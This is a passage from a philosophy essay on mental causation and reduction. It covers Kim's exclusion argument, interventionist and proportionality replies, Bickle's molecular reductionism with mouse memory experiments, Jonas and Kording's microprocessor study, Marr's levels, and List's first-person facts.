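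This also makes it risky to loosen the connection between the wish and N. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) suggest a weaker, probabilistic kind of supervenience to avoid the exclusion argument. If N only makes the wish likely, the wish could vary while N stays the same, which would make Baumgartner's test possible. But if N is still sufficient for the movement, the wish would probably fail the test.

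### Calculators

A further difficulty is that N may not guarantee the wish for water. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Many philosophers think someone there could be in the same neural state as a thirsty person on Earth and yet want that other liquid. If so, N guarantees the wish for water only in combination with the person's surroundings.

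Weslake shows that the result of an experiment then depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold N fixed, we can change the wish only by changing the surroundings, and the arm moves as before. If we hold the surroundings fixed instead, we have to change N to change the wish, and the arm may stay still. Interventionists count something as a cause if it makes a difference in at least one legitimate model, so the second experiment is enough for the wish to count as a cause.

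But a pocket calculator has the same structure. The meanings of its internal states depend partly on its circuits and partly on how people interpret its symbols. If the interpretation stays fixed, we can change the meanings only by changing the circuits' states, which may change the display. Yet it would be strange to say that the meanings cause the display. In other cases, though, something with this structure is a cause. The presence of air helps cause a struck match to light, although only the oxygen in it matters.

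So interventionists still have to explain why wishes are like air and not like the meanings in a calculator. Kim complained that citing true statements about what would have happened without the wish was "a mere reaffirmation of our belief" in mental causes. Weslake's repair goes further by giving a principled reason not to hold N fixed. But the calculator example shows that the theory can't yet separate real mental causes from idle ones, at least where content depends on a person's surroundings.

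### Scarlet and red

In 1992 Stephen Yablo argued that the wish could be a better candidate for the cause than N. His example was a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks when shown a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo calls being red proportional to the effect, because it includes everything that mattered to the pecking and nothing else. The triangle's being scarlet doesn't rule out its being red as a cause, since being scarlet is one way of being red. Similarly, if N is one way of wanting water, the wish may be proportional to the reaching, while N contains irrelevant detail.

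List and Peter Menzies reached a similar conclusion in 2009. They required a cause to make a difference, meaning that the effect happens if the cause is present and doesn't happen if it is absent. If a slightly different neural state would have led to the same reaching, the wish makes the difference rather than N. The higher-level cause can then exclude the lower-level one, which reverses Kim's conclusion.

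Taken strictly, though, this standard disqualifies too much. If N isn't a cause of the reaching, just as scarlet isn't a cause of the pecking, the reaching may have no physical cause in the required sense, in which case completeness fails. Red may be disqualified too, because if the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles it, the proportional cause would be the odd property of being shown red or tickled.

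In a comment on Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward gives a milder account of proportionality, as a matter of how much of the full range of dependencies a causal claim represents. On this account, "The triangle's being scarlet made the pigeon peck" can be true but less informative than it might be. This is more plausible, but it gives the wish no advantage over N as a cause. It only explains why we often learn more from hearing about the wish.

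Proportionality also depends on how we describe the effect. The wish may be proportional to reaching for the glass, but not to the hand's exact path through the air. Kim could reply that completeness always concerned the exact movement, which the wish has still not caused.

### Aspects of a realiser

In *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that mental and brain states don't compete as causes, because a higher-level property is an aspect of the lower-level properties that realise it. The parts of a ship, for example, do everything the ship does, and they also hold one another together, which the ship as a whole doesn't do. The ship's properties are therefore some of what its parts contribute. Likewise, the wish would be an aspect of brain state N, and it could move the arm without duplicating anything N does.

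On this view, higher levels are only partly distinct from lower ones, and neither is more fundamental. Piccinini says this solves the exclusion problem because higher-level properties have effects "without being redundant". The answer is attractive, since we don't treat a falling brick and its weight as competing causes of a broken window.

But it is less clear that the answer is a middle way. If the aspect is physical, the wish is identical to something physical, and Piccinini has given up distinctness, as flat physicalists do. If it isn't physical, Kim can ask again what it adds to a sufficient physical cause. The first option seems better, and it is compatible with multiple realisability, since many different neural states could share the same aspect. But the planet with the other liquid is still a problem, because if wanting water depends partly on a person's surroundings, it can't be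 an aspect of N alone. Piccinini could include the surroundings among the realisers, but the surroundings that make it a wish for *water* don't seem to help move the arm.

### The ability to do otherwise

List uses levels to defend free will as well as mental causes. Suppose physical laws are deterministic, so each complete physical state has only one possible future. A person wants a drink and has water and juice within reach. Two physical states, p and q, could realise this situation. The person will take the water if the state is p and the juice if it is q.

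A description in terms of wishes, beliefs and options doesn't distinguish p from q. Under that description, the same situation can lead to either drink, so both choices are open. List argues that this is the right level for asking whether the agent could take either drink, because options and choices belong to the level of agency and don't appear in physics. The fact that p has only one future therefore doesn't imply that the agent could take only one drink.

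The obvious objection is that the person was in fact in p. Nobody in p takes the juice, so only someone in a different physical state could take it. We seem to get the second possibility only by ignoring the physical difference that determines what happens. A rolled die has several possible results in the same sense, but it doesn't have free will.

List has a good answer about the die. Free will requires more than alternative possibilities. An agent must also have intentions and control its actions through them, and a die has no intentions. This answer makes List's defence of free will depend on mental causation, since intentions that caused nothing couldn't give anyone control.

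The objection about p is harder to answer. When we talk about abilities, we often do ignore fine detail. We say a good tennis player can return a serve even when they miss one, because we mean that they can do it in situations of that kind. If free will requires only this sort of ability, List's argument works. But some people want to know whether a person could have acted differently with every particle exactly as it was. List regards that as a question about physics, and for anyone who thinks responsibility depends on the answer, his argument doesn't address the right question.

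### The problem without levels

If levels are conventional, or if there are none, the puzzle about how a higher level can affect a lower one disappears. The remaining question is about wholes and parts, and both Eronen and Woodward can answer it. But the exclusion argument involves only a wish, a neural state and a movement. Kim placed the wish and the neural state at the same level, so someone who gives up levels still has to say which of the argument's premises is false.

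A conventionalist might go further and say that "the wish" and "N" are two descriptions of one thing. That would solve the problem by denying that the wish and N are distinct, but this denial doesn't follow from conventionalism about levels. A whale and a yeast cell don't fit into the same layers, for example, but that has no bearing on whether a wish is a neural state.

The problem remains even if people choose the variables. An interventionist chooses whether to study the reaching or the exact path of the hand, and whether to include the wish or N in the model. But the interventionist doesn't get to choose what happens to the arm when the wish changes. Weslake's rule against putting both the wish and N in one model also comes from the fact that N guarantees the wish, and it doesn't rely on levels.

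Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a cause is. If a cause is something whose changes would change the effect, the wish qualifies about as well as the temperature of a gas does, apart from the difficulty about calculators. Kim came to insist on a stronger notion, that a cause must produce its effect. On one version of this, the cause passes on something physical, such as energy, and it is hard to see what the wish could pass on that N doesn't. But that version may exclude N too. Schaffer has pointed out that nerve signals make muscles contract by releasing calcium, which unblocks sites where the muscle's proteins can bind. The energy for the contraction was already in the muscle.

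## Whether neural explanations can replace psychological ones

Even if a wish can make an arm move, neuroscientists might be able to explain the movement without mentioning the wish. The philosopher John Bickle thinks they already explain memory this way. His "ruthless reductionism" follows the practice of molecular neuroscientists, who alter a molecule or a cell and track what the animal does. Bickle considers a behaviour explained if the alteration reliably changes it and biochemists can trace the steps in between. Psychology helps researchers decide which behaviours to test, but on this view it adds nothing to the finished explanation. Craver's account of spatial memory includes a map in the hippocampus as a level between molecules and behaviour, whereas Bickle would link the molecules to the behaviour directly.

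### Mice without CREB

One experiment Bickle relies on concerns CREB, a protein that switches on genes in a neuron's nucleus. Repeated signals at a synapse activate CREB, and the neuron then makes new proteins that seem necessary for a lasting change in the synapse. In 1994 Roussoudan Bourtchuladze, Alcino Silva and colleagues tested mice with a mutation that removed two forms of CREB, α and δ. They gave each mouse a shock in a chamber, then later returned it to the chamber and measured how much it froze, a sign of fear. Half an hour after the shock the mutants froze about as much as normal mice, but a day later they froze much less. They also had trouble finding a hidden platform in a pool of water. In slices of their brains, long-term potentiation faded completely within 90 minutes.

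The half-hour test makes this persuasive because it shows that the mutants could feel the shock, recognise the chamber and freeze, so a general defect in their senses or movements can't explain the result a day later. But the mutation was present throughout the body from conception, so it could have affected brain development. Silva's group also reported in 1997 that the mutants had normal long-term memory if their training sessions were spaced out. Bickle could reply that spacing gives the remaining forms of CREB time to form the memory. Even so, the effect of the mutation depends on the training schedule, which isn't a fact about molecules inside the mouse.

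We can report the first result without the word "memory" by saying that mice lacking these forms of CREB freeze normally after 30 minutes and too little after 24 hours. We can report the second by saying how long the mice swim. But neither report gives us a reason to expect the other result. The claim that the mutants have poor long-term memory connects the two, and it also predicts that they will do poorly in tests that involve neither freezing nor swimming.

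Bickle could say that CREB makes the connection instead. But CREB also helps the liver control blood sugar, so "processes that need CREB" covers too much. Restricting the claim to the neurons that store what the animal learned would help, but it would bring back the psychological idea.

### Turning on the cells

In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues engineered mice so that active neurons in part of the hippocampus would make a light-sensitive channel, which let the researchers later activate those neurons with light. The neurons made the channel only while the mice were off the drug doxycycline. For five days the mice stayed on the drug and got used to a harmless chamber, with light shining into their brains for part of the time. The researchers then stopped the drug and shocked the mice in a different chamber, so that neurons active during the shock acquired the channel. When the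 mice were back on the drug and in the harmless chamber, they froze more during three-minute periods of light than during periods without it.

Freezing alone doesn't show that the light made the mice remember anything, since the light might have hurt or frightened them directly. But control mice that had visited the second chamber without a shock did not freeze when the light came on. Neither did those that had been shocked in one chamber but whose light-sensitive neurons had been active in another, harmless one. To cause freezing, the light therefore had to reach neurons that were active during the shock.

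This result can also be described without the word "recall", in terms of where each mouse had been and which neurons were active there. Bickle can accept that nobody would have thought of these controls without the idea of memory, because he gives psychology exactly this role in planning research. The disagreement is about whether psychology also belongs in the explanation.

A later experiment suggests that it does. In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues gave mice a drug that blocks protein synthesis just after a shock. The next day the mice froze very little in the chamber, as if they had forgotten, but light on the labelled neurons still made them freeze. The researchers concluded that the memory had survived although the chamber could no longer bring it back. If so, the CREB mutants might also have stored more than they could retrieve. Measuring how much they froze in the chamber could not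 show whether storage or retrieval had failed. Storage and retrieval are psychological notions, and here we use them to specify what sort of failure the molecular mechanism has to explain.

Bickle has since moved away from the idea of levels, arguing in a 2022 paper with André De Sousa and Silva that new research tools suggest a "levels-less" image of the behaving organism. On this view, reduction is no longer a descent from higher levels to lower ones, but that doesn't settle whether the finished explanation can omit the concept of memory.

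### Transistors and video games

Altering part of a system and tracking how its behaviour changes can mislead researchers who don't know how the system is organised. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, an early home-computer chip that engineers understand completely. Other researchers had already mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors from microscope photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every one. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

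Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Transistors work in small circuits that do things like add two binary digits, and a particular game may or may not need a particular circuit as it starts up. It would therefore be a mistake to call something a "Donkey Kong transistor" because removing it stops only that game.

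Jonas and Kording also treated each time a transistor turned on as a neuron firing. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, much as neurons in the visual system respond to light. Yet the five such transistors they examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brains, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation.

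Testing whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another correctly showed that the registers, where the chip holds numbers it is working on, influence the accumulator, where it collects results. But when the chip ran the game Pitfall, the same test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When the activity of all the transistors was reduced to six patterns, some also matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory. None of these analyses revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which is what an engineering student learns.

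Jonas and Kording had plenty of data, since their simulation of a microprocessor running video games produced about 1.5 gigabytes a second. They acknowledge that they recorded only the start of each game, and that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation such as addition. But a researcher would have to suspect that the chip adds before setting up that experiment.

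The parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that all the ones with faulty displays have damaged video cards, and concludes that the video card is responsible for the display. She is right, because the card has its own function, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

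### Whether brains are like chips

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a blog post by a neuroscientist, argues that comparing brains to computers is unfair to neuroscience. Engineers deliberately insulate the layers of a computer from one another, so that a game designer can ignore transistors and a chip designer can ignore games. Single transistors are therefore unlikely to correspond to anything in a game. Brains develop and learn through gradual changes to neurons that are already working together, which may tie their activity more closely to the animal's surroundings. Researchers have found cells that respond to a particular person's face, and can sometimes predict an animal's route from the activity of its neurons.

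Artificial neural networks also learn by gradual changes, and experiments on them have given mixed results. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes a network that Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained to recognise 450 types of object and 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some of its units harmed either face recognition or object recognition but not both, so these lesions revealed specialised parts. But Grace Lindsay and colleagues found units in another network that responded only to certain objects yet played no role in its ability to identify things. Gradual learning may make such methods more reliable, but a cell's responses can still be a poor guide to its function.

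Researchers have continued to test their methods on systems with known answers. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish whose circuits are fully known. After the researchers specified which connections existed, one method recovered their signs and approximate strengths. This is encouraging for mapping circuits, but it wouldn't have solved Jonas and Kording's problem, because they already knew the wiring and how each transistor worked.

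*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) returns to the 6502 chip and models it as transistors, as logic gates and as instructions, to test measures of how well a simpler causal model represents a more detailed one. The variables shared by all three models are the registers, each holding a whole number from 0 to 255, and a few status flags. None of these is a single transistor, so the models can be compared only after someone has worked out which groups of transistors form a register, something Jonas and Kording's methods had failed to reveal.

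### Marr's three levels

Jonas and Kording took one of their standards for understanding from David Marr, a vision scientist who complained that neuroscientists were learning a lot about the brain's parts but little about how it works. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that they should study any information-processing system at the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels.

The computational level concerns what the system has to work out, and why a given calculation would do it. Here the task is to estimate how soon the ball will hit. If the ball has width s, distance d and constant speed v, it fills an angle θ of about s/d in the visual field. That angle grows at a rate of about sv/d². Dividing the first by the second gives

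θ / (rate of growth of θ) ≈ d / v

which is the time left. A ball 0.2 metres wide, 10 metres away and moving at 5 metres a second fills about 0.02 radians and grows by about 0.01 radians a second, so it will arrive in 2 seconds. The width cancels out, so the viewer doesn't need to know how big the ball is, how far away it is or how fast it is moving.

The algorithmic level concerns the procedure. One procedure divides the angle by its rate of growth. Another calculates the distance from the difference between the two eyes' views, then divides the distance by the speed. An experimenter could tell them apart without examining the brain, because closing one eye would disrupt only the second. The implementational level concerns what carries out the procedure, such as neurons in a person or circuits in a car's braking system.

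These are levels of analysis, so they don't rank things by size. The time to impact is neither larger than the neurons that estimate it nor made up of them. A researcher can apply all three levels to the same tissue over the same half-second, and can also apply them to one neuron or a whole animal.

Marr thought that no level of explanation could replace another. By recording every neuron in the visual system, we might learn that the brain divides one quantity by another, but we wouldn't learn why the result is useful unless we also knew how approaching objects look. This is a good reason to think that facts about neurons alone can't replace the computational account. It is consistent with flat physicalism, however, because the objects and the light that reaches the eye are physical too.

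### Simplifications borrowed from computers

In Robertson and Wilson's collection, Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that Marr's levels are useful simplifications that neuroscientists borrowed from computers. An engineer can describe a program without mentioning voltages because other engineers made sure voltages rarely matter, but nobody did this for the brain. A neuroscientist who treats chemistry as mere implementation may get a manageable model, but the model's simplicity is not evidence that the brain's procedures are separate from its chemistry.

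A realist can answer that an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, and that some nervous systems do keep their overall activity steady while the details vary. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that helps drive a lobster's stomach, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. Very different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms, although nobody had designed the living circuit to be independent of its components.

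But this independence has limits. Marder's laboratory later found that circuits in crabs kept similar rhythms over a range of temperatures but broke down in different ways when they became too warm. A researcher can therefore ignore much of the chemistry when predicting the rhythm in ordinary conditions, but not when predicting how it will fail. This supports a modest realism about the algorithmic level, limited to some circuits under some conditions. It also supports Chirimuuta's warning against assuming that such a level exists before checking.

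*From cacophony to hierarchy* recasts Marr's levels as coarse-grainings to assess whether AI systems could be conscious. It groups together all physical systems that run the same algorithm, then all algorithms that produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Theories of consciousness differ over which details can be ignored without losing something consciousness depends on. The paper's illustrative estimates for current language models range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending partly on which theories the user favours. Its version of the computational level leaves out part of Marr's, because grouping algorithms by their outputs doesn't explain why those outputs are worth producing.

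### Explanations that work together

The philosopher Robert McCauley argues that people who expect neuroscience to replace psychology confuse two relations between theories. A theory can replace an earlier rival at its own level, as the oxygen theory of burning replaced the theory that burning things give off phlogiston. He thinks theories at neighbouring levels don't compete like this, and that their advocates usually borrow evidence and problems from one another. He calls this position explanatory pluralism. If he is right, neuroscience won't replace present psychology on its own, though a better psychological theory might one day do so.

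This depends on knowing which theories are at the same level, and psychology is hard to place. People once blamed seizures on demons, and neurologists now explain them by abnormal electrical activity in the brain. That looks like a neural theory replacing one about minds. McCauley could reply that both were medical theories and therefore rivals at the same level. But if we decide that two theories share a level because one replaced the other, no historical case could count against his rule.

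McCauley and Bechtel have also argued that researchers use identities between mental and neural processes as working hypotheses. If seeing motion just is activity in a certain area of the brain, whatever is true of one must be true of the other. Damage to that area should disrupt the perception of motion but spare colour vision, if colour vision depends on a different area. In the 1980s researchers described a patient with roughly this pattern, who could see colours but had trouble pouring tea because the stream looked frozen. Findings like this change psychology as well as neuroscience, since they suggest that seeing motion is a separate ability. On this account an identity doesn't eliminate the mental process. If the two processes are the same, explaining the neural one also explains the mental one.

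Bechtel adds that what a part of the brain does often depends on the larger system around it. A single synapse doesn't contain a map of a maze, and the hippocampus needs other areas, including the entorhinal cortex, to do its work. So he thinks neuroscientists have to study larger mechanisms as well as smaller ones. Bickle could correctly answer that the surrounding areas consist of molecules too, but researchers must still find out which areas matter, usually by studying whole circuits and tasks.

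### Psychology without levels

Rupert (2022), in *Mixed-grain Property Collaboration*, also expects the sciences to mix but would give up the idea of levels altogether. Some people with brain damage ignore everything on one side of them, a condition called neglect. To explain what such a patient draws, a researcher may have to mention both the damaged tissue and the patient's understanding of the instructions. The damage seems to belong to neuroscience and the understanding to psychology, but both appear in the same model.

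Even the data are hard to assign to a level. When someone presses a key in an experiment, we could say that the person pressed it or that a finger did, and the science doesn't seem to depend on which we choose. Rupert also cites Bechtel's account of research on the body's daily clock. Modellers began with equations for the rhythm inside a single neuron, then just added more equations to cover the influence of other neurons.

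Fodor's argument against reduction assumed that psychology has its own vocabulary, one level above that of the brain sciences. Rupert rejects levels, so he thinks we must also reject multiple realisability as a relation between them. He replaces it with the idea of a "multiply explainable" property. A psychological term is multiply explainable if it helps us predict measurements and the explanation of why it helps differs from case to case. For instance, patients' reports of pain might predict how fast they recover, and so might their hormone levels. Researchers might be able to explain why people with those hormone levels give those reports without finding any hormone that does exactly what the pain does.

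Rupert's main example is blindsight, in which people who report seeing nothing still do better than chance on visual tasks. Psychologists attribute this to unconscious perception. Rupert thinks a rough account of how a neural system could produce the behaviour is enough to show that nothing spooky is going on, even if no part of the account corresponds to unconscious perception.

This is a sensible standard for physicalism, because it requires only that everything in psychology be explicable by the physical sciences. But an explanation that meets it may be too sketchy to replace the psychological one. A rough neural account of blindsight might not predict which tasks a patient will pass, while an account in terms of unconscious perception could.

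Rupert is a realist about psychological properties, but he counts any state as real if measuring it helps to predict another measurement, whether or not anyone takes an interest in it. That protects memory and pain from elimination but gives them no special status. He also expects close matches between psychological and physical causes to be rare outside engineered systems such as computers. In the lobster's stomach, however, many settings of the cells produced the same rhythm with the same role in the animal, which suggests that such matches may be less rare than he expects.

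### Whether mechanisms imply identities

Other philosophers doubt that mechanistic explanation can be as neutral as Bechtel suggests. Molina Marchese (2026), in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations*, argues that mechanists are committed to identifying types of mental state with types of brain state. Put step by step, the argument is roughly this:

1. Mechanists explain a mental phenomenon by breaking it down into parts, locating the parts in the brain and working out how they act together.
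2. The parts must be real things of recurring types, or the explanation would be no more than a useful diagram.
3. The complete mechanism explains the phenomenon by being the phenomenon.
4. So each type of mental phenomenon is identical to a type of neural mechanism.

Molina Marchese rejects this conclusion about minds and regards it as a problem for mechanists. Brain networks change over time, different networks can do the same job, and the same network can do several jobs. A memory of a grandmother's eightieth birthday can stay basically the same while the mechanisms that support it vary. If so, mechanists can help psychologists but can't replace psychological explanations, and mechanists should accept multiple realisability.

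The argument's fourth step doesn't follow from its third. Even if the mechanism in one person's brain is that person's remembering of the party, not all remembering has to be a mechanism of that type, just as one clock can keep time with gears and another with a vibrating crystal. Mechanists need recurring types of part, such as NMDA receptors, to generalise from one brain to the next, but they don't need every mechanism for memory to use them. They could accept identities for one species at a time, as Kim did, or only for individual cases, as Fodor did.

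The argument works better against mechanists who claim that finding the mechanism in one kind of brain tells us what memory is in general. Bickle comes close to this claim when he treats a molecular pathway as the explanation of memory consolidation. But many mechanists, including Craver, only want to explain how a given system works.

### First-person facts

So far, a psychological explanation has meant one that anyone could check by watching or testing other people. List thinks consciousness involves facts that only a first-person description can express. In his theory of levels, these facts belong to a finer-grained level than the one science describes from the outside.

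Suppose Ann is looking at a tomato and Bob at a lime. Let w be the whole world as a complete science would describe it, with every particle in both brains. List also considers worlds as particular subjects experience them, which we can write as (w, Ann) and (w, Bob). "I see something red" is true in the first and false in the second, although both contain exactly the same third-person facts. The relation between the levels is

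(w, subject) ↦ w

Several first-person worlds map to one third-person world, so the first-person level is the lower of the two by List's definition. This reverses the usual picture, in which the mental is a coarse-grained description of the physical. List concludes that physicalism is false, because complete knowledge of the third-person world does not settle the first-person facts.

A physicalist can answer that "I" works like "here". A map can show every street in a city without showing where you are standing. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every truth about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest and throws thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Lewis took each god to be ignorant of his own position in the world, rather than of some further feature of it. On this view, the pair (w, Ann)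 adds to w only a marker that picks out Ann.

List's definition of levels makes this answer harder to reject. We could also pair w with places, so that "it is raining here" is true in (w, Oslo) and false in (w, Cairo). Each pair again determines w, so by List's definition, geography described from a particular place would be a level below physics. Few people would call that a discovery about reality. List needs to explain how subjects differ from places, and the natural answer is that there is something it is like to be Ann but not to be Oslo.

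That answer moves the argument from who is having an experience to what the experience is like. Many physicalists say that Ann has two ways of thinking about one brain state, as "seeing red" and as a pattern of neural activity, just as "water" and "H₂O" are two ways of thinking about one substance. Their opponents reply that chemists can explain from the properties of H₂O why water is wet and boils, while nobody can explain from the activity of neurons why red looks the way it does. Physicalists disagree about whether that is a gap in what we know or a permanent result of having two ways of thinking. Either way, putting subjects into the definition of a world doesn't by itself show that their experiences are non-physical.

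If List is right, neuroscience leaves out facts about Ann, but so does most of psychology. A record of her reports, reaction times and memory errors describes her from the outside, just as a brain scan does.
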